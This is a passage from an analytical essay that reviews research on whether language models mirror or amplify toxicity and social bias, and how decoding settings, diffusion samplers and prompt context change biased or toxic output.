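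It is unclear how well token filtering would work for toxicity. Medical text has a distinctive vocabulary, but many insults and stereotypes consist entirely of ordinary words, so a classifier would have more trouble deciding which tokens to remove. Earlier work cited by Rathi and Radford found that models trained on less toxic text were harder to teach to respond properly to toxic requests. Rathi and Radford found the opposite for medicine, where token-filtered models learned to refuse better than unfiltered ones. Both results may be right, because recognizing a medical question takes much less knowledge than answering it, while recognizing an insult takes much of the knowledge needed to write one.

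### Do models mirror their data or exaggerate it?

The experiments so far show that changing the training data changes the output, usually in the expected direction. They do not show whether an ordinary model reproduces the flaws in its data at the original rate. In a July 2026 commentary, *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji say that it does not. They call models "not just mirrors but amplifiers of bias" and conclude that cleaner training data will probably not be enough.

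Much of the evidence for amplification compares models with people. In one study, models judged speakers of African American English more harshly than speakers of Standard American English who said the same things, and recommended the death penalty for them more often. The stereotypes behind these judgements were more negative than any that people openly express today. This is a serious finding about the models' behaviour, but it doesn't show that they amplified the bias in their training text. Web corpora include anonymous abuse and writing from earlier decades, so a model could reproduce its corpus faithfully and still appear more prejudiced than people answering a survey.

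Another study cited as evidence of amplification is about image generators. Seshadri and colleagues found that much of the apparent amplification in these models can come from a mismatch between training captions and prompts. Many of the language models in this debate are also assistants, so differences between their output and web text could come from post-training.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues had models select candidates from invented social groups, so the training data could not have contained stereotypes about them. The models still developed preferences among the groups as they made selections, even though the experimenters controlled the candidates' quality. Bias can therefore arise without a matching bias in the data, and removing every stereotype from a corpus would not prevent it. Whether models exaggerate the stereotypes that a corpus does contain is a separate question.

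*Bias Out-of-the-Box* (Kirk et al., 2021) compared the occupations that GPT-2 assigned to people of different genders and ethnicities with US labour data. For most occupations, the model's skew resembled the labour market's, and where it differed, it tended to be closer to gender parity. GPT-2 still gave women a narrower and more stereotypical range of jobs than men. Because the study used the labour market as its baseline, it doesn't show how GPT-2's skew compares with that of its training text.

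*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) compares a model with its training corpus. ClinicalBERT is a masked model rather than a causal one, so it fills in a blank using the words on both sides. Its developers trained it on notes from one US hospital. Soetan inserted descriptions such as "Black female" into 98 sentences from those notes and measured how the probabilities of certain words changed relative to "White male". Of the 32 statistically significant differences, 21 ran in the opposite direction to the word frequencies in the notes. For example, "refused" appeared about twice as often in notes on Black patients as in notes on White patients, yet the model gave it a lower probability for Black women. Soetan concludes that the bias comes mainly from amplification inside the model.

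The audit's comparison does not support its conclusion. Amplification means that the model leans the same way as the corpus by a larger amount, and the audit never compares amounts. A model that leans the opposite way from the corpus has reversed the pattern. If a model doubled a disparity in the notes, the audit would count that as faithful reflection.

The baseline is also flawed because it measures a word's overall frequency in notes about a group, whereas the model's probability is for a particular blank in a particular sentence. Soetan acknowledges this limitation, and the same kind of mismatch inflated the results for image captions. The published frequencies also appear to come from very little text. All the rates for Black patients match whole-number counts out of 13,000 words, and those for Asian patients fit a total of only 2,100. If those totals are right, "agitated" occurs six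 times in the notes on Black patients, a rate of 4.62 per 10,000 words, compared with 4.38 for White patients. One fewer occurrence would reverse the difference. The paper also gives two sets of rates for "compliance" that point in opposite directions.

The audit shows that a model's associations can differ from simple word counts, as one would expect from the loose bound. Testing for amplification in a causal model would require a base model with public training text, plain sampling at a temperature of 1, and corpus frequencies taken from contexts that match the prompts. OLMo meets the first requirement, so researchers could run this test now.

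## What the decoding rule adds or removes

Decoding settings can make the same trained model's text more or less toxic or stereotyped. Whether a setting makes a pattern more or less frequent depends largely on how likely the pattern already was.

### How temperature changes the odds

Suppose a model gives token a the probability p and token b the probability q, from logits z_a and z_b. Both probabilities have the same softmax total in the denominator. It cancels from their ratio, so p/q = exp(z_a − z_b). Temperature divides both logits by T, and the new odds are

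exp((z_a − z_b) / T) = (p/q)^(1/T)

At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so a 60/40 split, which has odds of 1.5, moves to odds of 2.25, or 69/31. As T approaches zero, the exponent grows without limit and any uneven split approaches 100/0, which is greedy decoding. The table applies the formula to three choices between two tokens, with top-p for comparison.

| Option and its probability in the model | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Top-p (p = 0.9) | Greedy |
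|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped pronoun, 60% | 55% | 60% | 69% | 60% | 100% |
| Toxic word after a harmless prompt, 3% | 15% | 3% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Toxic word after a toxic prompt, 70% | 60% | 70% | 84% | 70% | 100% |

Plain sampling at T = 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 amplifies the majority stereotype and, in the same model, almost eliminates the rare toxic word. It also makes toxicity more frequent where toxicity was already the likelier continuation. Raising the temperature to 2 weakens the stereotype but makes the rare toxic word five times as common. Top-p at 0.9 removes the rare word and leaves the other two rows unchanged, because no single token in them reaches 90%.

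With more than two tokens, whether a token counts as "rare" or "common" depends on the probabilities of the others. Suppose a toxic word has a probability of 3% and the other 97% is spread evenly over 97 harmless words. The toxic word is the most likely single token, so its probability rises to 8.5% at T = 0.5, and greedy decoding picks it every time. Conversely, if 70 different insults have 1% each and one harmless word has 30%, the insults' combined probability falls from 70% to 7% at the same temperature.

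The general condition comes from differentiating the softmax. At T = 1, a small reduction in temperature raises the probability of token v only if

log p(v) > Σᵤ p(u) · log p(u)

The right-hand side is the average log-probability of the tokens the model would sample. For the 3% word, this corresponds to a probability threshold of about 87% with one competitor and about 1% with 97 competitors. Temperature acts on individual tokens, and the formula does not group them into "toxic" and "harmless" or "women" and "men".

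### Sharpening each token is not sharpening the text

The formula applies to one token at a time. When every token is sampled at T = 0.5, the softmax squares the token probabilities and rescales them at each step, by an amount that depends on the text so far. The probability of a whole text is therefore not simply squared and rescaled by a constant that is the same for all texts.

An example from Che and colleagues shows the difference. The probabilities are theirs, but the words are invented labels. "She resigned" has a probability of 0.35, "she stayed" 0.25, "he stayed" 0.40 and "he resigned" zero, so the first word is "she" in 60% of texts. Token-by-token sampling at T = 0.5 raises that share to 69%, while squaring the probabilities of whole texts and rescaling them lowers it to 54%.

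In this example, greedy decoding writes "she resigned" because "she" is the more probable pronoun. Beam search with a width of two finds "he stayed", which is the most probable whole text because all the probability for "he" is in one text, while the probability for "she" is split between two. Methods that search for probable whole texts therefore favour whichever group the model describes more predictably, unlike methods that sharpen one token at a time, which don't have this preference when choosing the pronoun.

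### Toxic words in the tail and in the head

According to the table, the same change in a decoding setting should lower toxicity after ordinary prompts and raise it after toxic ones. In *Leashing the Inner Demons*, Xu, He and colleagues (2022) found this pattern in two base models, GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and CTRL (1.6 billion). They used 5,000 creative-writing prompts, such as "Write a happy story about a dog", and the 5,000 most toxic prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*. For each prompt, the models generated up to 200 tokens under different settings of temperature, top-k, top-p and beam width. The researchers used Perspective to score the continuations without the prompts, and reported average toxicity.

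With story prompts, a lower temperature reduced toxicity. Raising p made no difference until it reached 0.9 for GPT-2 and 0.8 for CTRL, after which toxicity rose. Xu and colleagues conclude that toxic tokens sit mostly in the tail of the distribution, the least likely 10% or 20% of the probability mass. That is plausible, but an unlikely harmless token can also derail a story, and the text that follows may then score as more toxic.

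They also report that a larger k led to more toxicity after story prompts. Their figures for GPT-2 don't show this at small values of k. Average toxicity was 0.216 at k = 10, 0.206 at k = 20 and 0.209 at k = 40, so any rise must come at much larger values.

After toxic prompts, the trends reversed. GPT-2's average toxicity fell from 0.492 at k = 10 to 0.470 at k = 40. Toxic tokens were now among the most likely, so truncation kept them, while a larger k let in more harmless words. Beam search increased toxicity, especially with a wide beam. Xu and colleagues suggest that searching for a probable whole text selects likely tokens more often and reinforces the choice from one step to the next.

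After also considering quality and repetition, they recommend p between 0.8 and 0.9 or k between 20 and 40 for creative writing. These settings suit harmless prompts, but when a user types abuse, the same truncation keeps the abusive continuations and discards some of the alternatives.

### Is GPT-2 more toxic than its training text?

Xu and colleagues also claim that language models amplify the toxicity of their training data under every common decoding rule. Their evidence is that 5,000 samples from WebText, the web pages OpenAI used to train GPT-2, had an average toxicity of 0.133, while GPT-2's stories scored higher under every rule they tested.

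This comparison has the same fault as the one between image captions and prompts that don't mention gender, because story prompts are not a sample of WebText. Fiction contains villains, fights and swearing, so a model that imitated human fiction perfectly could well score above the average web page. A fair baseline would be the human-written stories for the same prompts in the WritingPrompts collection. Another would be text that GPT-2 writes without a prompt.

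The proposed mechanism is also poorly supported. Xu and colleagues compared how often each token occurs in WebText with the average probability GPT-2 gives it. The two were closely correlated (0.96), but GPT-2's distribution was flatter, which would make toxic words in the tail more likely to be sampled. If that caused the excess, cutting off the tail should remove it. But at k = 10, which limits sampling to the ten most probable tokens, the model's stories still scored 0.216.

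The flatness is also hard to interpret. Training pushes each token's average probability towards its frequency in the training text, by the same argument as the dial for toxic passages. A clear mismatch would be less surprising if the average covered other contexts, such as the stories. The published plot also shows only the 200 most frequent tokens, and few of those are likely to be insults.

So the experiment is good evidence of how decoding settings change toxicity, but weak evidence that GPT-2 is more toxic than its training corpus. Welbl and colleagues ran a better test of that when they sampled without prompts from their model trained on C4. Those samples were about as toxic as the corpus.

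### Re-ranking with a toxic copy

Xu and colleagues used the finding about heads and tails to build a decoding rule that takes toxicity into account. They first collected 130,000 texts that GPT-2 had generated after toxic prompts and fine-tuned a copy of the model on them. The copy's stories had an average toxicity of 0.592.

At each step the original model picks its k most likely tokens. The rule then chooses among them with probability proportional to

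exp(α · u − v)

where u is the token's logit in the original model and v its logit in the toxic copy. The experiments set α to 0. The original model therefore decides only which tokens are candidates, and among those the rule prefers whatever the toxic copy finds least likely. Favouring the copy's likely tokens instead pushes the text towards toxicity.

| Prompts | k | Ordinary top-k | Away from the toxic copy | Towards the toxic copy |
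|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 10 | 0.216 | 0.140 | 0.240 |
| Story | 20 | 0.206 | 0.134 | 0.257 |
| Story | 40 | 0.209 | 0.140 | 0.277 |
| Toxic | 10 | 0.492 | 0.261 | 0.580 |
| Toxic | 20 | 0.480 | 0.237 | 0.588 |
| Toxic | 40 | 0.470 | 0.242 | 0.596 |

The method roughly halved toxicity after toxic prompts, a much larger reduction than any ordinary setting achieved. PPLM, an earlier method that uses a separate classifier to adjust the model's activations, reached only 0.460 at k = 10 and took 0.330 seconds per token, compared with 0.061 for re-ranking and 0.043 for the unmodified model.

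Setting α to 0 probably lowers the quality of the text. The toxic copy is still a language model, so it gives high probabilities to ordinary words that fit the sentence. A rule that avoids the copy's most probable words avoids many of these too. This may partly explain why the diversity score rose from 54 to 83 on story prompts at k = 10.

### More varied text is often more negative

Most studies of social bias measure something milder than toxicity. One such measure is regard, a classifier's judgement of whether a text presents a person in a positive, neutral or negative light. Sheng and colleagues measured it as part of their 2021 survey, using prompts such as "The woman worked as". They generated 1,000 texts per group from each of three small models and compared top-k at 40 with top-p at 0.95. The shares of GPT-2's texts with negative regard were as follows.

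| Group in the prompt | Top-k | Top-p |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 35% | 46% |
| White | 24% | 36% |
| Gay | 53% | 53% |
| Straight | 18% | 31% |
| Man | 31% | 36% |
| Woman | 21% | 30% |

Sheng and colleagues describe top-p as "less biased yet more negative". The gap between texts about gay people and texts about straight people shrank from 35 points to 22, but only because the texts about straight people became more negative. Their top-k setting also used a temperature of 0.7, so the experiment can't separate the effect of truncation from that of temperature.

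On three other measures, beam search was the least biased rule, followed by greedy decoding. Two of those measures compare the sentiment of texts about different groups, and the third compares which words appear near female and male terms. Beam search does well on them because it repeats itself. For the same set of prompts, GPT-2 used 845 different words under beam search and 3,443 under top-p. One beam-search text about a Black person stated twice in a single sentence that he was known for his blackness. If a model writes nearly the same sentence about everyone, the measured differences between groups will be small, regardless of the sentence's content.

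Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*, varied one decoding setting at a time and generated 100 texts per prompt from GPT-2 and the similar GPT-Neo. They tested top-p sampling with p from 0.1 to 0.9, temperature sampling with T from 0.4 to 0.9, and top-k sampling with k from 10 to 2,000. More diverse text was more negative under all three rules, with correlations above 0.83. Human ratings of quality were not consistently related to negativity.

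Gaps between groups again narrowed as text became more varied. As temperature rose, the share of GPT-2's texts with negative regard increased from 15.6% to 28.1% for women and from 26.6% to 32.9% for men. In GPT-Neo, raising p increased that share from 14.2% to 34.9% for Christians and from 37.6% to 45.5% for atheists. A fairness score based only on gaps would count both changes as improvements, although the text about all four groups became more negative.

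The odds formula reproduces this pattern with a single choice. Suppose the model would describe one group negatively 30% of the time and another 40% of the time. At T = 0.5, these figures fall to 16% and 31%. The model describes both groups negatively less often, but the gap between them grows from 10 points to 15. A low temperature suppresses minority options most where they are rarest, so the group that already had fewer negative descriptions benefits more.

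Some comparisons reversed as the decoding settings changed. GPT-2's texts about Christians were more favourable than those about Muslims when p was low, but less favourable when p was above about 0.65. In GPT-Neo, the ranking of texts about Black and White people reversed at a k of about 250. Researchers who test different settings can therefore identify different groups as disadvantaged. Dhamala and colleagues found that most fairness studies used a software library's default settings or gave little reason for their choice, and some did not report the settings.

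### A contrary result for toxicity

Das and Balke (2022), in *Quantifying Bias from Decoding Techniques in Natural Language Generation*, reached the opposite conclusion about temperature. They tested GPT-2, two sizes of GPT-Neo and three versions of GPT-3 on prompts about Black and White people, with 150 continuations per prompt. Toxicity and negative sentiment mostly fell as temperature rose. In the tests on how respectfully models describe Black people, toxicity fell in 19 of 21 combinations of model and truncation. Neither k nor beam width had a clear effect.

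Their explanation is that a flatter distribution lets in more neutral words. The formula predicts this when the negative continuation is the likely one, as it is after a toxic prompt. The explanation would not apply to prompts that rarely lead to toxic text, yet Das and Balke report the same trend for White people, whose scores were much lower. The trend could arise there if one likely toxic token competes with many unlikely neutral ones, as in the example with 97 harmless words.

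Differences in measurement may also contribute. Das and Balke trained their own toxicity classifier and used a different sentiment threshold from Dhamala and colleagues. Their main statistic is a rank correlation over a handful of settings, which gives the direction of a trend but not its size. They also dismissed the few significant correlations in the other direction as chance results of sampling. Together, the two papers rule out a general claim that randomness makes text more or less hostile.

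### Agreement with stereotypes in newer assistants

Pandey and Chhetri (2026) tested seven assistants, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 4 Sonnet and Llama-3-70B, on stereotypes common in Nepal. They asked each model to rate its agreement with a stereotyped sentence and with a sentence that contradicts it, then measured the share of pairs in which the stereotype got the higher rating. When they varied the decoding settings on 405 pairs, this share rose from 0.364 to 0.414 as top-p went from 0.3 to 1, and from 0.36 to 0.43 as the temperature went from 0 to 1.

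Pandey and Chhetri say that a higher p amplifies explicit bias, but their figures are also consistent with more randomness rather than stronger bias. The models preferred the stereotype in a minority of pairs, and a flatter distribution makes minority choices more common. If the ratings were pure noise, the stereotype would win half the time, so adding noise should pull its share of wins from 0.36 towards 0.5. The stereotype's average lead in the pairs it won also grew slightly with temperature, from 25 to 27 points out of 100, but noisier ratings would widen the gaps too.

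The researchers also had the models complete the first six tokens of each stereotyped sentence. The share of completions counted as stereotyped stayed between 0.740 and 0.755. This stability is hard to interpret because the published scoring rule cannot have produced those figures. The rule counts a completion as stereotyped only if its similarity to the original sentence, measured by shared words, is above 0.7. If 74% of completions had passed, the average similarity would have been at least 0.52, but the paper reports 0.22.

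### Biased program code

Code offers a more concrete measure of bias, because a program either treats people differently or doesn't. Bias here means unfair decisions by the program, not security flaws. Sun, Chen and colleagues (*How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?*, 2026) asked models to write functions that score job applicants, students and patients. They counted a program as biased if it added or subtracted points for an attribute such as gender or race. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of biased programs fell from 0.51 at temperature 0 to 0.43 at temperature 1.

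The code's quality score from an automatic checker also dropped, from 0.71 to 0.65. This may account for some of the fall in bias, since the test can't flag a scoring rule that is missing or garbled. Qwen3-8B, which writes out its reasoning before the code, stayed between 0.62 and 0.64 at every temperature.

*Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (Rabbi, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on older assistants. Each of 343 tasks asked for a function that makes a decision about a person, such as whether they are suitable for a job. The researchers generated five programs per task and ran each one on invented people who differed in only one attribute, such as religion. They counted a program as biased if its answers differed between these people.

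| Model | T = 1.0 | T = 0.8 | T = 0.6 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60.6% | 60.3% | 64.4% | 67.7% | 69.1% |
| codechat-bison | 40.1% | 35.5% | 28.1% | 21.8% | 19.4% |
| CodeLlama-70B | 28.5% | 46.0% | 56.4% | 62.6% | 65.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36.7% | 44.4% | 42.7% | 41.2% | 38.6% |

GPT-3.5 and codechat-bison behave like the two-option example. As the temperature fell, biased programs became more common for GPT-3.5, where they were in the majority, and rarer for codechat-bison, where they were in the minority. CodeLlama does not fit this pattern, because its biased programs were a minority at T = 1 but more than doubled as the temperature fell.

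Differences between tasks cannot fully account for this. If lowering the temperature only turned each task's more common outcome, biased or unbiased, into its sole outcome, the share of biased programs could rise from 28.5% to at most 57%, because at least half of a task's programs must already be biased for bias to be the more common outcome. CodeLlama reached 65.2%, so the temperature must have affected choices inside the programs. Perhaps a biased condition on age or employment was the most likely next line at many points, while the fair alternatives were split among many different lines.

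The figures need some caution because, in two of the twenty settings, the share of programs biased on a single attribute is higher than the overall share, which is impossible if both count the same programs. The endpoints don't have this problem. Rabbi and colleagues conclude that bias is a structural property of the model and not an artefact of sampling. For CodeLlama, at least, their conclusion understates the role of sampling, since the same weights produced both 28.5% and 65.2%.

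### Stories that make a group look alike

A model can also stereotype a group by telling similar stories about all its members. Lee and Jeon (2025), in *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*, asked six models for 30-word stories about Black and White men and women. Five models wrote more similar stories about Black people than about White people. Five models also wrote more similar stories about women than about men.

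If the models were more certain of the next word when writing about Black people or women, the decoding rule would have fewer alternatives to sample, and the stories would be more uniform. Lee and Jeon tested whether certainty differed by computing the entropy of the 20 most likely tokens at each position. Entropy is low when one token dominates and high when many are equally likely. They found no difference between women and men in any model. Race made a consistent difference in only two models, in opposite directions.

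Lee and Jeon argue that this is why changing the temperature failed to fix the problem in earlier work by Lee. The null result is convincing but limited, because entropy doesn't take into account what the alternatives mean. A model's choice between "nurse" and "pilot" in one story may have the same entropy as its choice between "kind" and "caring" in another, though the first choice changes the story and the second hardly does. A higher temperature would vary the wording in both cases but leave the second kind of story just as uniform. The more likely cause is what the model has learned to generate about each group.

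### A sampler that changes who appears

The sampler of a diffusion language model also chooses which positions in the text to fill in first, and Che and colleagues showed in October 2026 that this choice can override the model's own probabilities. In the most striking case, 21% of LLaDA's stories about managers had a female protagonist, compared with 66% under the model's own probabilities.

At every step, LLaDA's sampler draws a token for each remaining blank, keeps a few of these tokens and turns the rest back into blanks. The commit rule determines which tokens to keep, and LLaDA's default keeps those with the highest probabilities. Suppose a blank has a 60% chance of "he" and a 40% chance of "she". A drawn "she" scores lower than a drawn "he", so the sampler is more likely to discard it and draw again later. In one recorded step, a blank where the sampler had drawn "She" ranked 25th of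 28. The same blank ranked third when the rule scored each blank by its most likely token instead of the drawn one.

Che and colleagues call the default rule "peeking", because it looks at the drawn token before deciding whether to keep it. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that peeking multiplies the odds by a further factor:

odds in the output = (p/q)^(1/T) × Γ

Γ is at least 1 when p is the larger probability. The estimate is 2.3 for the diffusion model LLaDA, which by itself would lower an option's probability from 40% to 22%. For Dream, another diffusion model, the estimate is about 50.

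The slope of 1.80 across 60 occupations reflects both this effect and sampling with a temperature of 0.5 and a top-p of 0.9. Without peeking, the slope at the same settings was 1.53, so most of the excess over 1 does not come from peeking. Peeking is distinctive because temperature cannot undo it, and the slope was still 1.73 at T = 1. Writing one token per step without peeking gave a slope of 1.01 at T = 1, as the theory of plain sampling predicts, but LLaDA's text at that temperature was full of stray Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters.

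The order of writing had a separate effect. LLaDA fills in the blanks it is most confident about first, and these early words tended to suit a male protagonist. To test this, Che and colleagues began stories either in order of confidence or in random order, stopped just before the first gendered word, and finished them all in random order. For occupations with a roughly even gender split, 69% of the stories begun in order of confidence had a male protagonist, against 49% of those begun in random order. Writing faster, with four tokens per step instead of one, raised the male share for these occupations from 55% to 80% under the default rule.

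The two effects together do not explain the result for managers. The line fitted to all occupations, including its shift towards men, predicts a female share of about 60% for an occupation where the model's probability is 66%. The observed share for managers is only 21%, so the manager stories are an extreme case.

Che and colleagues propose a remedy, Fork-First Sampling, which chooses the protagonist's gender before the model writes anything else. The method runs the model once before any text is filled in and finds the position most likely to hold the first gendered pronoun. It then samples a gender from the model's probabilities at that position, inserts the matching pronoun and uses the ordinary sampler to fill in the rest. The slope fell to 1.04 for LLaDA and 1.05 for Dream, and the text became more fluent. The extra pass adds about 2% to the computation.

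A slope near 1 means that the output still reproduces the model's stereotypes accurately. Fork-First Sampling can also sample from a chosen target, and when the target was equal numbers of women and men, both models came within 1.4 points of it. Asking for a specific gender in the prompt achieved the same balance, but about 3% of those stories described the protagonist's gender as unusual, compared with less than 0.5% with Fork-First Sampling.

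Che and colleagues also gave the same prompts to Qwen2.5-7B, a causal assistant. Its share of female protagonists was 78.6% at T = 1 and 81.7% under greedy decoding, so the most extreme sharpening possible raised the share by only three points. Under the formula for a single choice, it would have risen to 100%. But the share is an average over 60 occupations and could hide larger changes within them. If 60% of protagonists were female in half the occupations and 40% in the other half, greedy decoding could make the first half entirely female and the second entirely male, and the overall share would stay at 50%.

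## How the prompt and earlier tokens carry toxicity forward

A causal model predicts each token from the prompt and the tokens it has already written. An insult in either makes another insult more likely, because people who write one insult tend to write more, and the model has learned this pattern from their text.

### Three words from two kinds of source

Suppose the training text comes from two kinds of source. Rough sources supply 5% of texts, and 30% of their words are hostile. Calm sources supply the other 95%, and 0.5% of their words are hostile. (These figures are invented.) Let H stand for a hostile word and M for a mild one, and suppose that each word is independent of the others once the source is fixed. Bayes' rule then gives the probabilities that a perfectly trained model would have to use:

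| Words so far | Chance that the source is rough | Chance that the next word is H |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 2.0% |
| M | 3.6% | 1.6% |
| M M | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| H | 76% | 23% |
| H M | 69% | 21% |
| H H | 99% | 30% |

The 2.0% in the first row is 0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.005. Most hostile words come from rough sources, so one hostile word raises the chance that the source is rough to 76%. The next word is then hostile with probability 0.76 × 0.30 + 0.24 × 0.005, or 23%. A mild word afterwards barely lowers the risk. Three hostile words in a row occur in about one text in 740, compared with one in 130,000 if every word had an independent 2% chance of being hostile. Any model that fits the text well has to produce roughly these numbers, even if it has no list of sources.

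However, the average share of hostile words across all texts stays at 2.0% for the first, second and third words. An opening H raises the risk of later hostility much more than an opening M lowers it, but far more texts begin with M, so the two effects cancel exactly. Carrying hostility forward concentrates it in fewer texts without adding to the total, so if toxicity rises as a model writes, something else must be causing it.

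A user's prompt is different because it isn't sampled from the model's distribution. If the prompt is hostile, every continuation starts in the lower half of the table.

### RealToxicityPrompts

The standard experiment on prompts dates from 2020, when the largest public models had no safety training. Gehman and colleagues took sentences from an open copy of GPT-2's training corpus, which consists of web pages linked from Reddit. Toxic sentences are rare there, so the researchers drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale. They used the first half of each sentence as a prompt, which gave them 21,744 toxic prompts, with a score of at least 0.5, and 77,272 non-toxic ones. The prompts averaged about 12 tokens.

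Five models generated 25 continuations of each prompt. The model CTRL takes a label for the type of source at the start of the text, and the researchers ran it with a web page label and with a Wikipedia label.

| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Same, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Same, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
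| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| CTRL (web) | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| CTRL (Wikipedia) | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

Toxic prompts led to more toxic text in every model. But about half of the harmless-looking prompts also produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 (last column), the result the paper is best known for. Model size made little difference. GPT-3, with about 1,500 times as many parameters as GPT-1, did only slightly better.

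The toxicity probability probably understates the effect of the prompt because it cannot go above 1. If every prompt in a group carried the same risk, GPT-2's figures would mean that 8.1% of individual continuations were toxic after toxic prompts and 2.6% after the others, a ratio of about three instead of about two.

Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts that drew at least one continuation scoring 0.9 for toxicity from each of the five models. These prompts tended to be toxic themselves, or to end in an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of" that often precedes an insult.

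### How harmless were the harmless prompts?

The non-toxic prompts include more openings of toxic sentences than ordinary text does. Half of the 100,000 sentences were toxic as a whole, but only about 22,000 of the first halves were, so at least 35% of the non-toxic prompts came from sentences that a person finished in a toxic way. Even a perfect imitator of human writing would produce some toxic text from these prompts. The experiment shows that GPT-2 can produce abuse when the user has typed none, but its rate of about one prompt in two does not apply to everyday use.

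The same sampling makes it hard to tell whether people carry toxicity through a sentence less than models do. In the human sentences, toxic first halves went with slightly less toxic second halves (a correlation of −0.08), whereas *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a large Google model, reports that the toxicity of the model's continuations closely followed that of the prompt. It describes such models as sometimes "overly-strongly influenced by their prompt". Choosing sentences that are toxic as a whole pushes the human correlation down, because when the first half is mild, the second half has to supply the toxicity. *GLaM* attributes the high toxicity of human continuations after mild prompts to this sampling. A fair test would need human continuations of prompts chosen without looking at how the sentences ended.

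### Newer models and single words

Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on seven open models. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B had a toxicity probability of 98.75% on toxic prompts and 20.33% on non-toxic ones. For the version tuned to follow instructions, the figures were 62.79% and 2.58%. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern. Tuning lowered Llama's toxicity probability on both kinds of prompt, but the ratio between the two rose from about five to about 24.

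These percentages are not comparable with those from 2020, because the prompts and the version of Perspective differ. The paper also describes toxicity probability as an average score. That cannot be right, because 98.75% is higher than the model's reported maximum of 0.84. The numbers make sense if they are the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, as in the original experiment.

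Changing the prompt tests its influence more directly. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) describes a method that replaces words in a prompt with underscores, generates new outputs and checks whether the unwanted behaviour becomes rarer. When GPT-2 received the request "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times, most of the stories had a negative tone. Without "horrible", the average tone became positive, although many stories were still negative.

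For toxicity, the method masked words in prompts to Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B, again with 100 outputs per version. Masking a single word was usually enough to bring the share of toxic outputs below the chosen threshold. This result overstates the effect of single words, partly because the search tests them first and stops after five successes. The threshold was also very low because toxic output was rare, so a prompt that barely exceeded it in the first batch could fall below it in the next by chance, whichever word was masked.

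An instruction is also part of the context, and it can reduce toxicity. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, gave instruction-tuned models 1,200 toxic prompts from the 2020 collection. Telling the models to avoid toxic language lowered their toxicity score from 17.72% to 13.46%, so most of the effect of the toxic prompts remained.

### Do errors build up over long outputs?

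During training, a model always continues human text, but when it writes, it continues its own. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and the worry is that errors could compound, because an odd token creates an unfamiliar context, which the model handles badly, and the text then drifts further from anything in the training data. Even a perfect model would show the ordinary carry-over in the table, and this drift would add to it.

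Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, put limits on the damage. Let ε be the model's average error per token when it continues human text, and R its total error over T tokens when it continues its own. Then

Tε ≤ R ≤ T²ε

Total error is at its lower limit when a mistake has no effect on later tokens, and at its upper limit when every mistake can spoil all the tokens after it. In tests of the smallest GPT-2 on Wikipedia passages, with completions of up to 512 tokens, total error exceeded the lower limit by 39% under plain sampling, 61% under greedy decoding and 70% under beam search.

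They describe this growth as near-quadratic, but the total error stayed far closer to the lower limit than to the upper limit, which is almost 50,000% higher over 500 tokens. The reference for correct predictions was another GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia, so some of the measured error may reflect text drifting from Wikipedia's style towards that of the wider web.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) reached a more reassuring result in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* by changing the text that a model continues. If exposure bias is serious, a model should write better after a human passage than after one of its own, and the advantage should grow as the passage gets longer. On a standard measure of similarity to human text, the ratio between the two conditions stayed between 0.998 and 1.003 for passages of 20 to 60 tokens, so the two conditions barely differed. Shuffling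 the words of the human passage did more harm, with ratios from 1.06 to 1.10, but the model still returned to fairly good prose.

A model can return to grammatical text after a garbled passage and still carry over some of the passage's content. In one published sample, the model received a string of random words that included "Canterbury" and soon wrote about "New Canterbury City". A model could continue an insult in the same way.

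More recent work finds a clearer effect on accuracy. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running sum over many turns and planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were no less affected. Models that reason at length before answering were not affected even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. The effect also depends on the task. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models can still keep a counter that only goes up by one under conditions where they fail at the running sum.

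*From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) examined 111 answers in which an assistant had stated a wrong fact and built on it. Replacing that fact with the correct one and letting the model continue reduced the share of answers with later errors from 92.5% to 48.1%. Substituting a different wrong fact reduced it about as much. The early words clearly influenced the later ones, but the models answered only 2 of the 111 questions correctly when asked afresh, so they were not suppressing correct answers they could otherwise give.

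None of these experiments measured toxicity. For the unfiltered C4 model that Welbl and colleagues trained, the toxicity probability was slightly lower for texts of up to 100 tokens than for texts of up to 20 (0.37 against 0.44 after non-toxic prompts, and 0.86 against 0.87 after toxic ones). If hostility built up quickly, the longer texts should have been toxic more often. The comparison is imperfect, because the longer test removed unfinished sentences, which prevents some false alarms, and a single insult may count for less in a longer text. The evidence therefore supports the claim that early errors affect later accuracy, but not that toxicity generally grows with length.

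### A source tag that lowers toxicity

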